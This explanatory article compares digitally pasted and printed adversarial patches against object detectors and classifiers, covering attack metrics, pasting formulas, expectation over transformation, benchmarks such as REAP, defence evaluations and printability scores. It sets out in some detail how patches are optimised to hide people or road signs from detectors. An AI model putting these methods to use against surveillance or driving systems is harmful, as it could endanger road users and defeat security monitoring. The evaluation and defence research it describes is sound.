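# Digitally pasted and printed adversarial patches: how the two tests differ and what the difference measures

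## Adversarial patches, pasted tests and printed tests

An adversarial patch is a pattern, typically the size of a sticker or a poster, that makes an image-recognition model misclassify or miss an object when the pattern is in view. Software computes the patch against a particular model. It starts with random coloured pixels, measures how well the model still recognises the objects in a set of training images, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make recognition worse. The finished pattern can go on a T-shirt, a road sign or the roof of a car.

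Researchers test patches in two main ways. In a pasted test, software inserts the patch into existing photographs of real scenes and the model processes the altered files. In a printed test, someone prints the patch, places it in a scene and photographs or films it. The two tests can give very different results. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches cut object detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, while printed stickers of the same patches cut it only to 0.90. The gap is the difference between a patch's success in the pasted test and its success in the printed test. Part of it comes from ink, light and lenses, and part can come from differences between the tests that are unrelated to printing, such as a change of scene or scoring rule.

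The first adversarial examples (images that an attacker has altered to make a model err) came before patches and carried a faint change in every pixel. The attacker sets a small limit, usually written ε, on how far each pixel may move from its original value, so that a person sees no difference. An attacker can't make such a change to every point of a real street, and Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, note that this early noise had no counterpart in the real world. But the noise can survive printing. Kurakin and colleagues, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), printed whole altered pictures and photographed the pages with a phone, and many of the pictures still fooled the classifier.

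A patch may change only the pixels inside its own border, but it may use almost any colours there. Brown and colleagues introduced the idea against classifiers, and the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) explains that the classifier responds to the patch instead of the objects around it. Because the pattern does not depend on the scene, an attacker can make it without knowing the lighting, the camera angle or what else will be in view, according to *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023). Some patches can work without touching their target. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested a "local" patch, which must overlap the object it hides, and a "global" patch, which was meant to work from anywhere in the scene but worked only within a limited distance of the object.

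### Detectors and the scores that measure an attack

A classifier assigns one label to a whole image. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and names each one. Both attach a confidence to their answers, a number between 0 and 1. Many detectors also compute an objectness score, the confidence that a box contains an object of any kind. YOLOv2, the detector that Bagley and colleagues attacked, computes such a score at each of many fixed positions in the image, and their optimisation pushes down the highest of them:

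*L* = max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ),

where *p*ᵢ is the objectness at position *i*. If even the highest score is low, no box is left to draw.

A patch hides an object if it lowers the object's confidence score below the detection threshold, the score below which the program discards a box. An object with a score of 0.66 counts as found at a threshold of 0.5 and as missed at 0.7. A fall in average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66 may therefore mean that the patch hid most of the objects or hardly any of them.

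The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of objects recognised without the patch that the model gets wrong or misses with it. Objects that the model fails to recognise without the patch are excluded because the patch did not cause those failures. In film, experimenters usually count frames, but several hundred frames of one person crossing one car park are not several hundred independent trials. The rate also depends on the decision threshold. Hu and Xu (2025), in *Incomplete Physical Adversarial Attack on Face Recognition*, raise this objection for face recognition and instead score each attack by the distance between the model's numerical description of the attacked face and its description of the person the face is supposed to pass for, which requires no threshold.

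Average precision (AP) also avoids having to choose a single confidence threshold. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Lowering the threshold lets through more boxes, which raises recall but usually lowers precision. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies, for one class of object, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over classes. A strong patch lowers both AP and mAP. Whether a box counts as correct depends on its overlap with the true box, normally measured as intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

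AP and ASR can give conflicting results for the same patch. A patch that causes many false boxes lowers AP even if the detector still finds every real person, but false boxes don't affect ASR. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) uses both metrics to compare defences. The gap between pasted and printed tests can't be measured by comparing a pasted result in AP with a printed result in ASR.

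Scores also depend on how much a patch's maker knows about the model under attack. An attack is white-box when the maker has full knowledge of the model, and black-box when the maker could not inspect it. In *APRICOT* (2019), a dataset of photographs of printed patches, most patches worked much better against the model used to make them than against other models. If makers test a pasted patch on one detector and the printed patch on another, both the printing and the change of detector can lower its success rate.

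### Four ways of testing a patch

The easiest test writes the patch directly into a photograph's pixels. Before any outdoor tests, *APRICOT* inserted each patch into 15 pictures from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, at varying positions and angles and at sizes from 5 to 25% of the image. The patch reaches the model with exactly the colours the optimiser chose, apart from some blending of neighbouring colours when the software resizes or rotates it.

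A more careful version warps and relights the patch before insertion, so that it fits the surface in the photograph. *REAP* (2023), a benchmark of 14,651 road-sign images, comes with software that fits any digital patch to the place, tilt and lighting of each sign. Other teams apply generic disturbances. The tests in *DePatch* (2024) mask a chosen fraction of the patch to imitate something standing in front of it, among other changes. Two older person-hiding patches, AdvPatch and AdvTexture, held their own there only with no disturbance, and lost much of their effect as soon as the experimenters applied any. The *DePatch* researchers had a rival patch to promote, but the finding has a consequence for everyone else: "success in the pasted test" is a different number for different pasted tests, and so is any gap that starts from it. (Patch makers use similar random changes during optimisation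 too, under the name expectation over transformation, or EOT.)

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, extend the same idea to three dimensions. They reconstruct a real place from many photographs, attach the patch to a surface in the reconstruction and render it from new viewpoints. They object that ordinary pasting treats the patch as a flat overlay, which can keep facing the camera when a real sheet of paper would be turned away or too small to read.

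The third test uses a printer and a camera but no real object. Wu and colleagues, in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), call their version "paper dolls". They printed the first 20 images of a COCO subset, printed the patches separately, laid the paper patches on the paper people and photographed the result, which saved the time and expense of making clothes. The dolls did only slightly better than large posters in real scenes, and both fell short of the digital simulation. Because the printouts looked faithful, Wu and colleagues concluded that most of the loss came from the camera's own processing, pixelation and compression. This is a judgement from a small sample, but it shows that an intermediate test can locate a loss as well as measure it. However, a flat picture simplifies the patch's three-dimensional position relative to its target, and *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack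 Patch* points out that some targets have no sensible printed substitute.

In the fourth and most expensive test, experimenters put the printed patch on the real object and record it with a camera. For *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), they printed patches on coated paper, laid them on car roofs or around the cars, and photographed them from about 40 metres up and from a drone at about 60 metres. They recorded cars in sun and in shade, parked and moving.

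| Test | Printer's colours | Position on the object | Light on the patch | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch written into the pixels | absent | flat overlay | absent | absent for the patch |
| Patch warped and relit, then inserted | sometimes imitated | imitated | imitated | sometimes imitated |
| Paper patch on a printed picture, photographed again | real | flat, on paper | real, but that of the room | real |
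| Printed patch on the real object | real | real | real | real |

Some designs fall between pasted and printed tests. Hu and Xu print an adversarial sticker, photograph it, and digitally paste the photograph onto the forehead in a photo of a face. The pasted image therefore includes distortions from a real printer and camera, though the sticker is never placed on skin. In a comparison using 25 volunteers and four face-recognition models, they report that this method resembles a fully physical attack more closely than a fully digital attack does. Bagley and colleagues keep the real camera and room but show patches on a flat screen instead of paper and replace people with life-sized cardboard cut-outs, so that reprinting and changes in pose don't affect the comparison between patches.

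Names for these tests are unsettled. "Semi-physical" has a clear meaning in industrial control system security, where *ICSSIM* (2022) applies it to testbeds in which software simulations replace some of the essential components. By analogy, it would suit a pasted test, in which the scene is real and the patch is software. But it would also suit Hu and Xu's forehead sticker, which they call "incomplete physical". "Physical" is only slightly clearer. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the "physical-world evaluation" consists of two experiments, one that prints already patched images and photographs them, and one that places printed patches in real scenes. The survey *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022) distinguishes attacks by stage. A physical attack manipulates the real object or interferes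 with the camera's imaging process, whereas a digital attack comes later in the recognition pipeline. By that definition, the type of attack depends on how the patch enters the image, however realistic the photograph is.

### Why researchers paste, and why they print

The obvious reason to paste patches digitally is that printed tests take more money and work. *REAP* calls real-world tests "exceptionally costly". Yuan and Zhang describe repeating a printed test over many camera paths as laborious, hard to reproduce and, for driving, often unsafe. Bagley and colleagues say the overhead of making and testing patches is why many papers measure success digitally and then offer only a limited, qualitative demonstration in the real world.

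Small printed tests are also imprecise. Hu and Xu point to an earlier face-recognition study with 10 volunteers and put the error of its success rate at 10%, against 1% for 100 volunteers. These figures are the amount by which one volunteer's result changes the rate. The sampling error is larger. If the true success rate is 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with 10 volunteers and 5 with 100. A pasted test can use thousands of images and takes only some computing time.

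Pasting also lets the experimenter run the model on the identical image with and without the patch. Every other pixel stays the same, so any change in the output comes from the patch. In a printed test, the two photographs always differ in other ways, because the person shifts her weight, a cloud passes or the camera picks a new exposure. Any of these changes may make the detector miss a person it had scored just above its threshold. Experimenters can average out these differences over many photographs or suppress them with screens and cardboard.

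Printed tests matter because an attacker in the street cannot edit the camera's files. Hu and Xu write a digital attack as *x* + *r*, where *x* is the image and *r* the adversarial change, and a physical one as *x* + *r* − *θ*, where *θ* is what is lost to printing, lighting, distance and photography. They therefore assume that the digital result is the best attainable, but only a printed test can establish whether a given patch loses anything, and how much. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, found their printed patches "entirely ineffective" in a desert, and concluded that the real-world threat from adversarial examples may be overstated.

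Most laboratories need both tests, starting with the pasted one. Pasting eliminates patches that fail even under ideal conditions, which was its purpose in *APRICOT*. Printing then shows how the remaining patches perform in front of a camera.

### Measuring the gap

The gap is the success rate in the pasted test minus the success rate in the printed test, for the same patch, model and kind of scene. It measures the effect of printing and photographing only if nothing else changes, so the threshold and the metric must be the same, and the two sets of images should show the same places from the same distances and angles.

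Published comparisons often miss one of these conditions. The *APRICOT* team used the same thresholds for pasted and printed patches, a confidence of 0.3 and an IoU of 0.10. But they pasted the patches into COCO pictures and photographed the printed ones elsewhere, so a difference between the two results mixes the effect of printing with the effect of new surroundings. Schack and colleagues came closer to a matched design. They put the printed patch in an indoor scene of everyday objects and digitally inserted the same patch into images of that scene, at the same size when they compared rotations. The pasted patch was stronger there too, so a change of surroundings is unlikely to explain the difference.

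Matching the views matters because an average can hide a gap between the two tests. Yuan and Zhang photographed printed patches in seven real scenes and compared their success rates with those from two kinds of simulation. Overall agreement with the photographs was 93.54% for ordinary image transformations and 99.30% for three-dimensional reconstruction. But in close, oblique views, the transformed patches could show high success rates where the printed patch almost never worked.

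The remaining condition is a control patch, which is a blank, random or unoptimised patch of the same size and in the same place as the adversarial one. Any object on a person's chest hides part of the body, and a detector may miss the person for that reason alone. The control measures how often this happens. *DePatch* includes a patch of random noise among its comparisons, and Bagley and colleagues used both random noise and a blank screen. The net success of a patch is its attack success rate minus the control's rate.

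Each test needs its own control, because a pasted square and a printed square may not hide the same number of people. A pasted square lies flat and fully visible on each body, while a paper one bends, tilts and catches the light. To see how this affects the arithmetic, suppose that in each test 100 people appear in the images, that a detector finds 90 of them with no patch, and that adding a square never makes it find someone it had missed.

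| Invented figures | Pasted test | Printed test |
|---|---|---|
| People detected with no patch | 90 | 90 |
| People detected with a grey square | 60 | 70 |
| People detected with the patch | 20 | 55 |
| Raw success of the patch | 70 of 90, or 78% | 35 of 90, or 39% |
| Success of the grey square | 30 of 90, or 33% | 20 of 90, or 22% |
| Net success | 40 of 90, or 44% | 15 of 90, or 17% |

The printed patch hid 35 people and the pasted patch hid 70, so the printed patch kept half of the raw effect. After subtracting the people hidden by a plain grey square in each test, the counts are 15 and 40, so the printed patch kept only three eighths of the net effect. The printed grey square hid 20 people, so covering people with a piece of paper accounts for more than half of the 35.

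Correcting for the control narrows the gap between the pasted and printed tests from 39 percentage points to 28, because the grey square hid more people when pasted than when printed. The corrected result looks milder in percentage points but worse in shares. Readers can check both measures if a paper gives all six counts.

The number of people detected without a patch should also be measured again for the printed test. Suppose, in the same invented example, that the light is poor on the day of the printed test and the detector finds only 80 people with no patch, while the other printed counts stay the same. The raw success of the printed patch is then 25 of 80, or 31%, but an experimenter who reused the count of 90 from the pasted test would report 39%. The same mistake changes net success less, from 19% to 17%, because the difference between grey square and patch is 15 people in either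 case.

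## How a patch is pasted into a photograph

Pasting software builds the altered photograph pixel by pixel, with a formula that mixes two pictures:

*x′* = (1 − *α*)·*x* + *α*·*C*(*T*(*P*)).

Here *x* is the original photograph and *P* is the patch, both stored as red, green and blue values between 0 and 1 at each pixel. *T* is the geometric step, which shrinks the patch, rotates it and moves it to its place in the photograph. *C* is the colour step, which changes the patch's brightness and contrast and adds random noise. At each pixel, the mask *α* is 1 where the patch covers the photograph, 0 where it does not, and between 0 and 1 along the patch's edge. The model processes the resulting picture, *x′*. If an edge pixel has the value 0.2 in the photograph and 0.8 in the patch, and *α* is 0.5 there, its value in *x′* is 0.5.

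In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues used an early form of this procedure against classifiers, rescaling the patch and inserting it at a random place in a random photograph. A patch that hides people has to be placed on a person, so the software must first find the people in the photograph.

### From the person's box to the detector's score

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, ran the detector on unaltered photographs and put the patch at the centre of each box it drew around a person. Because the detector supplies the boxes, this works on any photographs or video, including footage from the place an attacker has in mind. They used INRIA, a standard set of pedestrian photographs, because it mostly shows whole bodies. In COCO, a hand alone can count as a person, so a patch meant for the chest could end up on a hand.

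The software next scales the patch to a fraction of the box. Suppose the patch is 300 pixels wide, the person is 200 pixels high, and the patch's side should be a fifth of that height. The patch then covers 40 by 40 image pixels, so each image pixel has to represent about 56 patch pixels (7.5 in each direction). A fifth is realistic, because the printed patch that Thys and colleagues filmed was about 40 cm square, a little over a fifth of an adult's height.

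Shrinking 90,000 patch pixels to 1,600 image pixels discards most of the pattern, and which part remains depends on the shrinking method. Plain linear interpolation computes each new pixel from the four nearest patch pixels, so in this example it would use only 6,400 of the 90,000, about 7%. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* describes the same effect in a 250 by 150 pixel patch, where the software "almost never used" some pixels. Wu and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, so that the optimiser would adjust the rarely used ones too. A camera leaves no such gaps, because each point on its sensor collects light from an entire small area of the paper.

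The software then rotates the patch and changes its colours. Thys and colleagues turned the patch by a random angle of up to 20 degrees each way, varied its size, brightness and contrast, and added random noise. Wu and colleagues also shifted and sheared the patch, and in one variant warped it to imitate crumpled cloth. Brightening can push a pixel value above 1, the largest that an image file can hold, so the software reduces it to 1. If the brightness rises by 0.2, two neighbouring patch pixels at 0.85 and 0.95 both become 1, so the contrast between them disappears.

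After blending in the patch, the software resizes the whole photograph to the detector's input size. Wu and colleagues used 640 by 640 pixels for the YOLO detectors. If the photograph in the example is 1,280 pixels square, the 40-pixel patch shrinks again to 20 pixels, and each input pixel now covers 15 patch pixels in each direction.

The detector then processes the picture, and the experimenter counts the people it still finds. At a confidence threshold of 0.4, Thys and colleagues found that their best patch left 26.46% of people detected, against 87.14% for a patch of random noise. Without a patch, the detector found 100%, because the reference boxes came from the same detector. The attack success rate was therefore 73.5% for the best patch and 12.9% for the random-noise control, a net success of 60.7 percentage points.

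### What the procedure assumes

The formula does not account for depth, so the pasted patch covers objects that would partly hide a real sheet of paper, such as a crossed arm, a shopping bag or the shoulder of a passer-by. When two people overlap in a photograph, the software pastes a patch into both boxes, and the patch meant for the person behind can land on the person in front.

The software also puts the patch in the right place and at the right size, as far as the box allows. Thys and colleagues noticed that when their pasted patch failed, it was usually off the person's centre, although it had always been at the centre of the box during optimisation. When they filmed a printed version, holding it in the correct position seemed to matter a good deal. Software uses the intended position on every box, whereas a person holding a board has to judge it by eye. The software can still get the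 size wrong when part of the person is hidden. If a parked car hides the lower half of the 200-pixel person, the box may be only 100 pixels high and the pasted patch only 20 pixels wide, but a real board would still measure 40 pixels.

The colour step applies one change of brightness and contrast to the whole patch, so the lighting is even, with no shadow across part of it and no sunlit folds. In the simple version this change is random, so a patch can look bright on a person standing in deep shade.

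The patch has sharp edges unless the software softens them. On a patch of 40 by 40 pixels, 156 of the 1,600 pixels, almost a tenth, lie on the border. Wu and colleagues listed border artefacts as one possible reason why pasted patches work better than printed ones, though they attributed most of the difference to the camera.

Finally, the software adds the patch after a lens, a sensor and usually a compression program have altered the rest of the picture. The patch's pixels therefore stay cleaner than those around them, especially if the experimenter saves the result in a lossless format.

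### Expectation over transformation

Patch makers know that no print will ever look exactly like the digital file, so they build variation into the optimisation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called the method expectation over transformation. An ordinary attack searches for the picture *z* that makes a chosen wrong label *y* as probable as possible. EOT maximises an average instead:

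E*ₜ*[log *P*(*y* | *t*(*z*))],

where *t* is a random transformation, such as a rotation combined with a change of brightness, *P*(*y* | *t*(*z*)) is the probability that the model gives to the label *y* after that transformation, and E*ₜ* is the average over all the transformations the maker has chosen to allow. (A further term keeps *z* close to its original appearance.) The optimiser can't compute the full average, so at every step it draws a few random transformations and improves the picture for those. For a patch that hides people, the makers replace the label's probability with the objectness scores, which they try to lower.

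The maker chooses the range of transformations. For flat images, Athalye and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 22.5 degrees each way, scaling from 0.9 to 1.4, small shifts in brightness, and noise. They made 1,000 altered images, tested each under 1,000 new random transformations from the same ranges, and obtained the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time on average. To prepare for 3D printing, they widened the ranges to include light from half to double strength and an error of up to 30% in each colour. They then printed a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, each with a pattern over its whole surface. The classifier gave the intended label in 82 of 100 photographs of the turtle and 59 of 100 photographs of the baseball. The simulated average of 83.4% comes from 200 other textures and narrower ranges, so subtracting the printed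 results from it would not measure the gap between simulation and print.

Athalye and colleagues warn that EOT guarantees nothing outside the chosen range of transformations, which limits what a pasted test can show. Thys and colleagues tested their patches with the same process they had used in training, including the random transformations. The test photographs were new, so the result shows that the patch works on people who weren't in the training set. But the same program produced the rotations, brightness changes, noise, method of shrinking and edges in both training and testing. If that program has a quirk, such as using only certain patch pixels, the optimiser can exploit it, which will also raise the patch's test score. A high score may then mean that the patch suits its own simulator, and it can't show whether the simulator covers the changes that printing and street conditions produce.

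*Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors* (Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong et al., 2022) proposes a framework for testing patches outside their training conditions. The framework sorts the changes in conditions into radiometric ones (weather, brightness, image compression), geometric ones (size, rotation, distance from the position used in training) and changes to the detector itself. It scores a patch by comparing the detector's accuracy under each change with its accuracy under the training conditions and its accuracy when there is no patch.

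They tried two of these changes on three published patches, using the detector YOLOv2 and PASCAL VOC, another standard collection of photographs. Each patch was 100 pixels square in a 416-pixel image, was optimised in the top left corner, and was meant to affect the detection of people elsewhere in the picture without touching them. A patch by Saha and colleagues lowered the detector's AP for people from 76.13% to 59.36%. Against the same type of detector with different learned parameters, AP was 75.55%, so almost none of the effect remained. With the patch in the bottom right corner, AP was 74.28%, compared with 80.01% for a matching set of pictures without a patch, so the loss shrank from about 17 points to 6.

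Another patch, by Lee and Kolter, cut AP to 10.56%, almost entirely by making the detector draw false boxes on the patch itself. AP returned to 74.36% when Labarbarie and colleagues ignored those boxes.

Labarbarie and colleagues conclude that such patches pose a low threat in realistic conditions, but their evidence is narrower. They optimised the patches for one fixed corner, with no variation in placement, so a weaker effect in the opposite corner was to be expected. They did not print the patches, and they left out the radiometric results because their observations disagreed. The experiment does show that a pasted patch's effect can fall sharply when a single training condition changes, even though both tests are digital.

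### REAP: a separate paste for every sign

*REAP*, a road-sign benchmark, calculates the patch's distortion from each photograph instead of choosing it at random. Its signs come from 8,433 of the 20,000 street-level photographs in Mapillary Vistas, a collection in which annotators had outlined the objects. For each sign, software traces the outline, fits a polygon or an ellipse to it, and picks four key points, such as corners. It uses these points to compute the perspective warp that lays a flat patch onto the tilted sign. A triangular sign has only three usable points, which are enough to stretch and skew the patch but not to apply perspective. The researchers checked every annotation by hand.

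To relight the patch, the software multiplies its pixel values by a contrast factor *a* and adds a brightness offset *b*. The offset is the value that 20% of the real sign's pixels fall below, and the factor is the difference between that value and the one that 80% fall below. If those two values are 0.10 and 0.40 on a sign in shade, *b* is 0.10 and *a* is 0.30, so a black patch pixel becomes 0.10 and a white one 0.40. The software uses the same two numbers for red, green and blue, so an orange street lamp makes the patch brighter or darker but not more orange.

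The appendix to *REAP* gives essentially the formula at the start of this section, but with the relighting done before the warp. The software warps the mask together with the patch, which softens the mask's hard edge, and clips the values after each step. One graphics processor processes one or two pictures per second, and a full evaluation takes about five hours.

To compare the paste with real prints, the makers also photographed 11 signs in four places, each with and without a printed patch, and digitally pasted the same patch into the photograph without one. The average error in the position of the patch's corners was 1.13 with the perspective warp and 1.72 with only moving and scaling. The relit pixels differed from the photographed ones by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. These comparisons check the patch's appearance but don't establish how many more or fewer signs a detector would miss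 if the patches were real.

*REAP* gives patch sizes in inches, because signs come in standard sizes. The smallest patch is 10 by 10 inches, the medium one is 10 by 20, and the largest is two 10-by-20 rectangles. On a 36-inch stop sign, the smallest covers about 9% of the surface and the largest about 37%. Stop signs also come in 24 and 48 inches, and the size can't be determined from the photographs, so *REAP* assumes one size per type of sign. If a sign assumed to be 36 inches was really 24, the 10-inch patch corresponds to a print less than 7 inches wide.

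As a simple baseline, the researchers took one clean drawing of each sign type, added the patch, rotated the sign by up to 15 degrees and placed it at random in a street picture. The comparison used a version of the benchmark with 11 sign types and three detectors, and the attackers had full access to each detector.

| Attack success rate | Faster R-CNN, simple paste | Faster R-CNN, REAP | YOLOF, simple paste | YOLOF, REAP | DINO, simple paste | DINO, REAP |
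|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 73.1% | 39.2% | 88.6% | 38.9% | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Medium patch | 88.3% | 56.1% | 91.1% | 52.8% | 72.6% | 38.4% |
| Large patch | 99.6% | 82.0% | 100.0% | 86.1% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The simple paste gave a higher rate than REAP every time, by 29 to 50 percentage points for the small patch and 13 to 18 for the large one. The sign types that were easiest to attack in the simple paste were also not reliably the easiest in REAP. These figures include no control patch, although the large patch covers more than a third of a stop sign. The paper's conclusion puts the success of clearly visible patches on undefended detectors below 28%, which is hard to reconcile with this table.

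The comparison between drawn and photographed signs changes more than the lighting. In REAP's own tests, switching off only the relighting raised the success rate by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. Replacing the perspective warp with a cruder one had a much smaller effect. Much of the simple paste's advantage therefore seems to come from patches that are brighter and higher in contrast than the scene allows.

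*REAP* also tests how much a patch's success depends on being optimised in the simulator it is tested in. The test uses detectors trained on patched images, which makes them hard to fool. On one such Faster R-CNN, small patches optimised with the simple paste succeeded on 43.9% of signs in the simple paste and on 2.7% in REAP. Small patches optimised in REAP's own rendering succeeded on 5.1% there. On YOLOF the three figures were 73.4%, 12.2% and 17.7%. The poor fit therefore explains only a few points of the fall, and most of it came from the harder test. Adding extra random colour changes and noise during optimisation barely helped. The small patch made an ordinary Faster R-CNN miss 15.4% of signs without them and between 15.4% and 16.1% with them.

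REAP is still a pasted test, because it adds the patch after the photograph is taken. If a branch hides part of the sign, the formula can paste the patch over the branch, and it turns a shadow across the sign into even dimming. Road signs are also easy to model with a geometric warp because they are flat and rigid.

Some researchers simulate the whole scene instead. *PADetBench* (2024) ran more than 8,000 evaluations of 23 attacks and 48 detectors in simulated surroundings. Simulation keeps the conditions under control and lets pictures with different patches line up exactly, which is hard to achieve outdoors. *REAP* argues that such environments take a lot of labour to build and lose much of the realism.

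### A defence benchmark built on pasted images

Test results for defences against patches depend on the same choice. Many defences find the patch in the picture and blank it out before the detector runs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, by Zheng and colleagues, compares 11 defences on 94,000 images, all with pasted patches. According to its supplement, the team picked 1,000 photographs with people from INRIA and COCO and pasted each patch meant to hide people onto every labelled person in them. Patches meant to make a detector report a person who isn't there were pasted at random places in photographs without people. Each of the 94 patches was used on 1,000 pictures. Pasting also meant that nobody had to label the patches by hand, because the software had set their positions.

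The printed part is much smaller, with one frame for every 174 pasted images. Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and took 540 frames with a phone, or 18 per patch, at 3, 6 and 9 metres, at five levels of light and at angles from −90 to 90 degrees. Three distances and five light levels make 15 combinations before any change of angle, so each condition has very few frames per patch. The attack weakened with distance, and the defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, which is roughly how a flat pasted patch always appears.

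Most defences that did well on pasted images also did well on the phone frames, but the ranking changed near the top. On pasted images, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard raised the detectors' average AP for people from 30.74% with no defence to 76.53%, 76.12% and 75.94%. On the phone frames, many other methods did better than PAD. It still found and removed the printed patches, but it also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them.

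The benchmark's advice on training defences also rests on pasted images. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their own pictures and report an average gain of 15.09 points of AP. One of them, SAC, went from 4.17% to 71.29% against a patch design absent from its training set. The test images were pasted too, so a defence could have scored well merely by learning to spot the crisp borders of a pasted patch.

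A result in the supplement fits that worry. When the team retrained NAPGuard on the photographed patches of *APRICOT*, its AP against the same unfamiliar design fell from 52.21% to 43.85%. They take this as a sign that *APRICOT* generalises poorly. The dataset's small size (1,011 images) may fully explain the drop, but it could equally come from training the defence on photographed patches and testing it on pasted ones. Running the retrained defences on the 540 phone frames would help to separate the two explanations.

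## What printing does to the colours

The colour step in ordinary pasting software makes a patch brighter or darker, but it doesn't model how a printer changes the colours. A screen emits red, green and blue light, and the three values stored for a pixel set the strength of each. A printer puts down cyan, magenta, yellow and usually black ink, and each ink absorbs part of the light that falls on the sheet. The print can't look brighter than the bare paper, and even dense black ink reflects a little light. Real inks also absorb some light that an ideal ink would reflect, so the most vivid greens and blues on a screen can't be printed.

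The gamut is the set of colours that a given printer and paper can reproduce. An optimiser that can use any mixture of red, green and blue will usually produce some colours outside the gamut. Colour-management software replaces each of these with a colour on the gamut's edge, so two colours that differ in the file can print identically. For example, if a patch has narrow stripes in two vivid greens, both outside the gamut, the stripes may merge into plain green, and any effect that depended on their contrast disappears.

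### The non-printability score

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), introduced a penalty for such colours, the non-printability score (NPS), in their work on printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition. In the form that later papers use, the score is

NPS(*P*) = Σ min { |*p* − *c*| : *c* ∈ *C* },

where the sum runs over every pixel colour *p* in the patch *P*, *C* is a list of printable colours, and |*p* − *c*| is the distance between two colours in red, green and blue values. For each pixel, the software finds the nearest colour on the list and measures how far away it is. Suppose that a patch has only two pixels, one pure green (0, 1, 0) and one pure black (0, 0, 0), and that the nearest printable colours are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The distances are 0.49 and 0.17, so the score is 0.66. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets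 Computer Vision* (2022) gives a version that squares each distance, which punishes a few very unprintable pixels more than many slightly unprintable ones.

During optimisation, the software multiplies the score by a small weight and adds it to the quantity that the optimiser minimises. The optimiser can therefore keep an unprintable colour if the colour's effect on the detector lowers that quantity by more than the weighted score raises it.

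The score is also only as accurate as its list of printable colours. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) object in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* that researchers report it widely but typically compute it from a generic set of colours, without measuring their own printer. If the generic list includes a green that the printer can't make, a patch made entirely of that green gets a perfect score of zero but still prints in the wrong colour.

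Some researchers object instead that the non-printability penalty removes colours the attack needs. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) reports that when printed patches were meant to make a detector report a stop sign, its confidence stayed below 0.5. The paper attributes this to the penalty, but a poor colour match or a blurred camera image could lower the confidence just as well.

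Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) measured their own printer's colours for *DOEPatch*. Following Sharif and colleagues, they printed a palette covering a fifth of the RGB colours, photographed it with a phone, and reduced the photographed colours to 30 for the non-printability score. They then optimised three patches to hide people and printed them, each 30 centimetres square, on white cotton T-shirts.

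To check the prints, Tan and colleagues compared hue histograms, which count how many pixels have each hue, between the patch files and the printed patches. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a complete mismatch, the three patches scored 0.82, 0.83 and 0.82. They credit the score used to optimise the patches with greatly reducing the loss of colour, but they would need a print of a patch optimised without it to show that. A hue histogram also ignores how vivid or dark each colour is and where it lies on the patch, so a print could be much duller than its file and still score close to 1.

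They also measured the average difference between neighbouring pixels, which was between 1.5% and 5.8% lower in the prints than in the files. They attribute the drop to colours that the printer couldn't reproduce. This fits the idea that neighbouring colours merge at the edge of the gamut, but a phone camera's blur would have the same effect. They scored their pasted patches in average precision and their T-shirts in attack success rate, so none of these measurements can be tied to a gap in success.

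### A learned model of the printer and camera

A list of printable colours describes only the ink. In *Connecting the Digital and Physical World* (2019), Jan, Messou and colleagues tried to reproduce all the changes an image undergoes between the file and the photograph. They printed 200 ordinary pictures on an inkjet printer, photographed the pages with an iPhone 6s, and trained a neural network to turn each file into an imitation of its photograph. At the same time, they trained a second network to distinguish the imitations from the real photographs, and trained the first to make that harder.

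They used the network to make whole pictures altered with faint noise, not patches. For each of 102 new pictures, they produced an imitation photograph, added noise to it, printed the result and photographed the page from the front. They aimed to make a classifier give each picture the label it had considered least likely. For comparison, they ran three existing methods on the same pictures.

| How the noise was made | Chosen label in the file | Chosen label in the photograph of the print |
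|---|---|---|
| Plain noise, no preparation for printing | 100% | 0% |
| Noise optimised over random changes and photographs of clean prints | 100% | 55% |
| Noise optimised over random rotations, scalings and shifts (EOT) | 100% | 78% |
| Noise added to an imitation photograph, with EOT | 100% | 91% |

Here the pictures, the classifier and the metric are the same in both tests, so one column can be subtracted directly from the other. The difference ranges from 100 percentage points for plain noise to 9 for the learned model. Printing destroyed the plain noise but barely affected the pictures underneath, since the classifier still recognised 97% of the unaltered pictures after printing.

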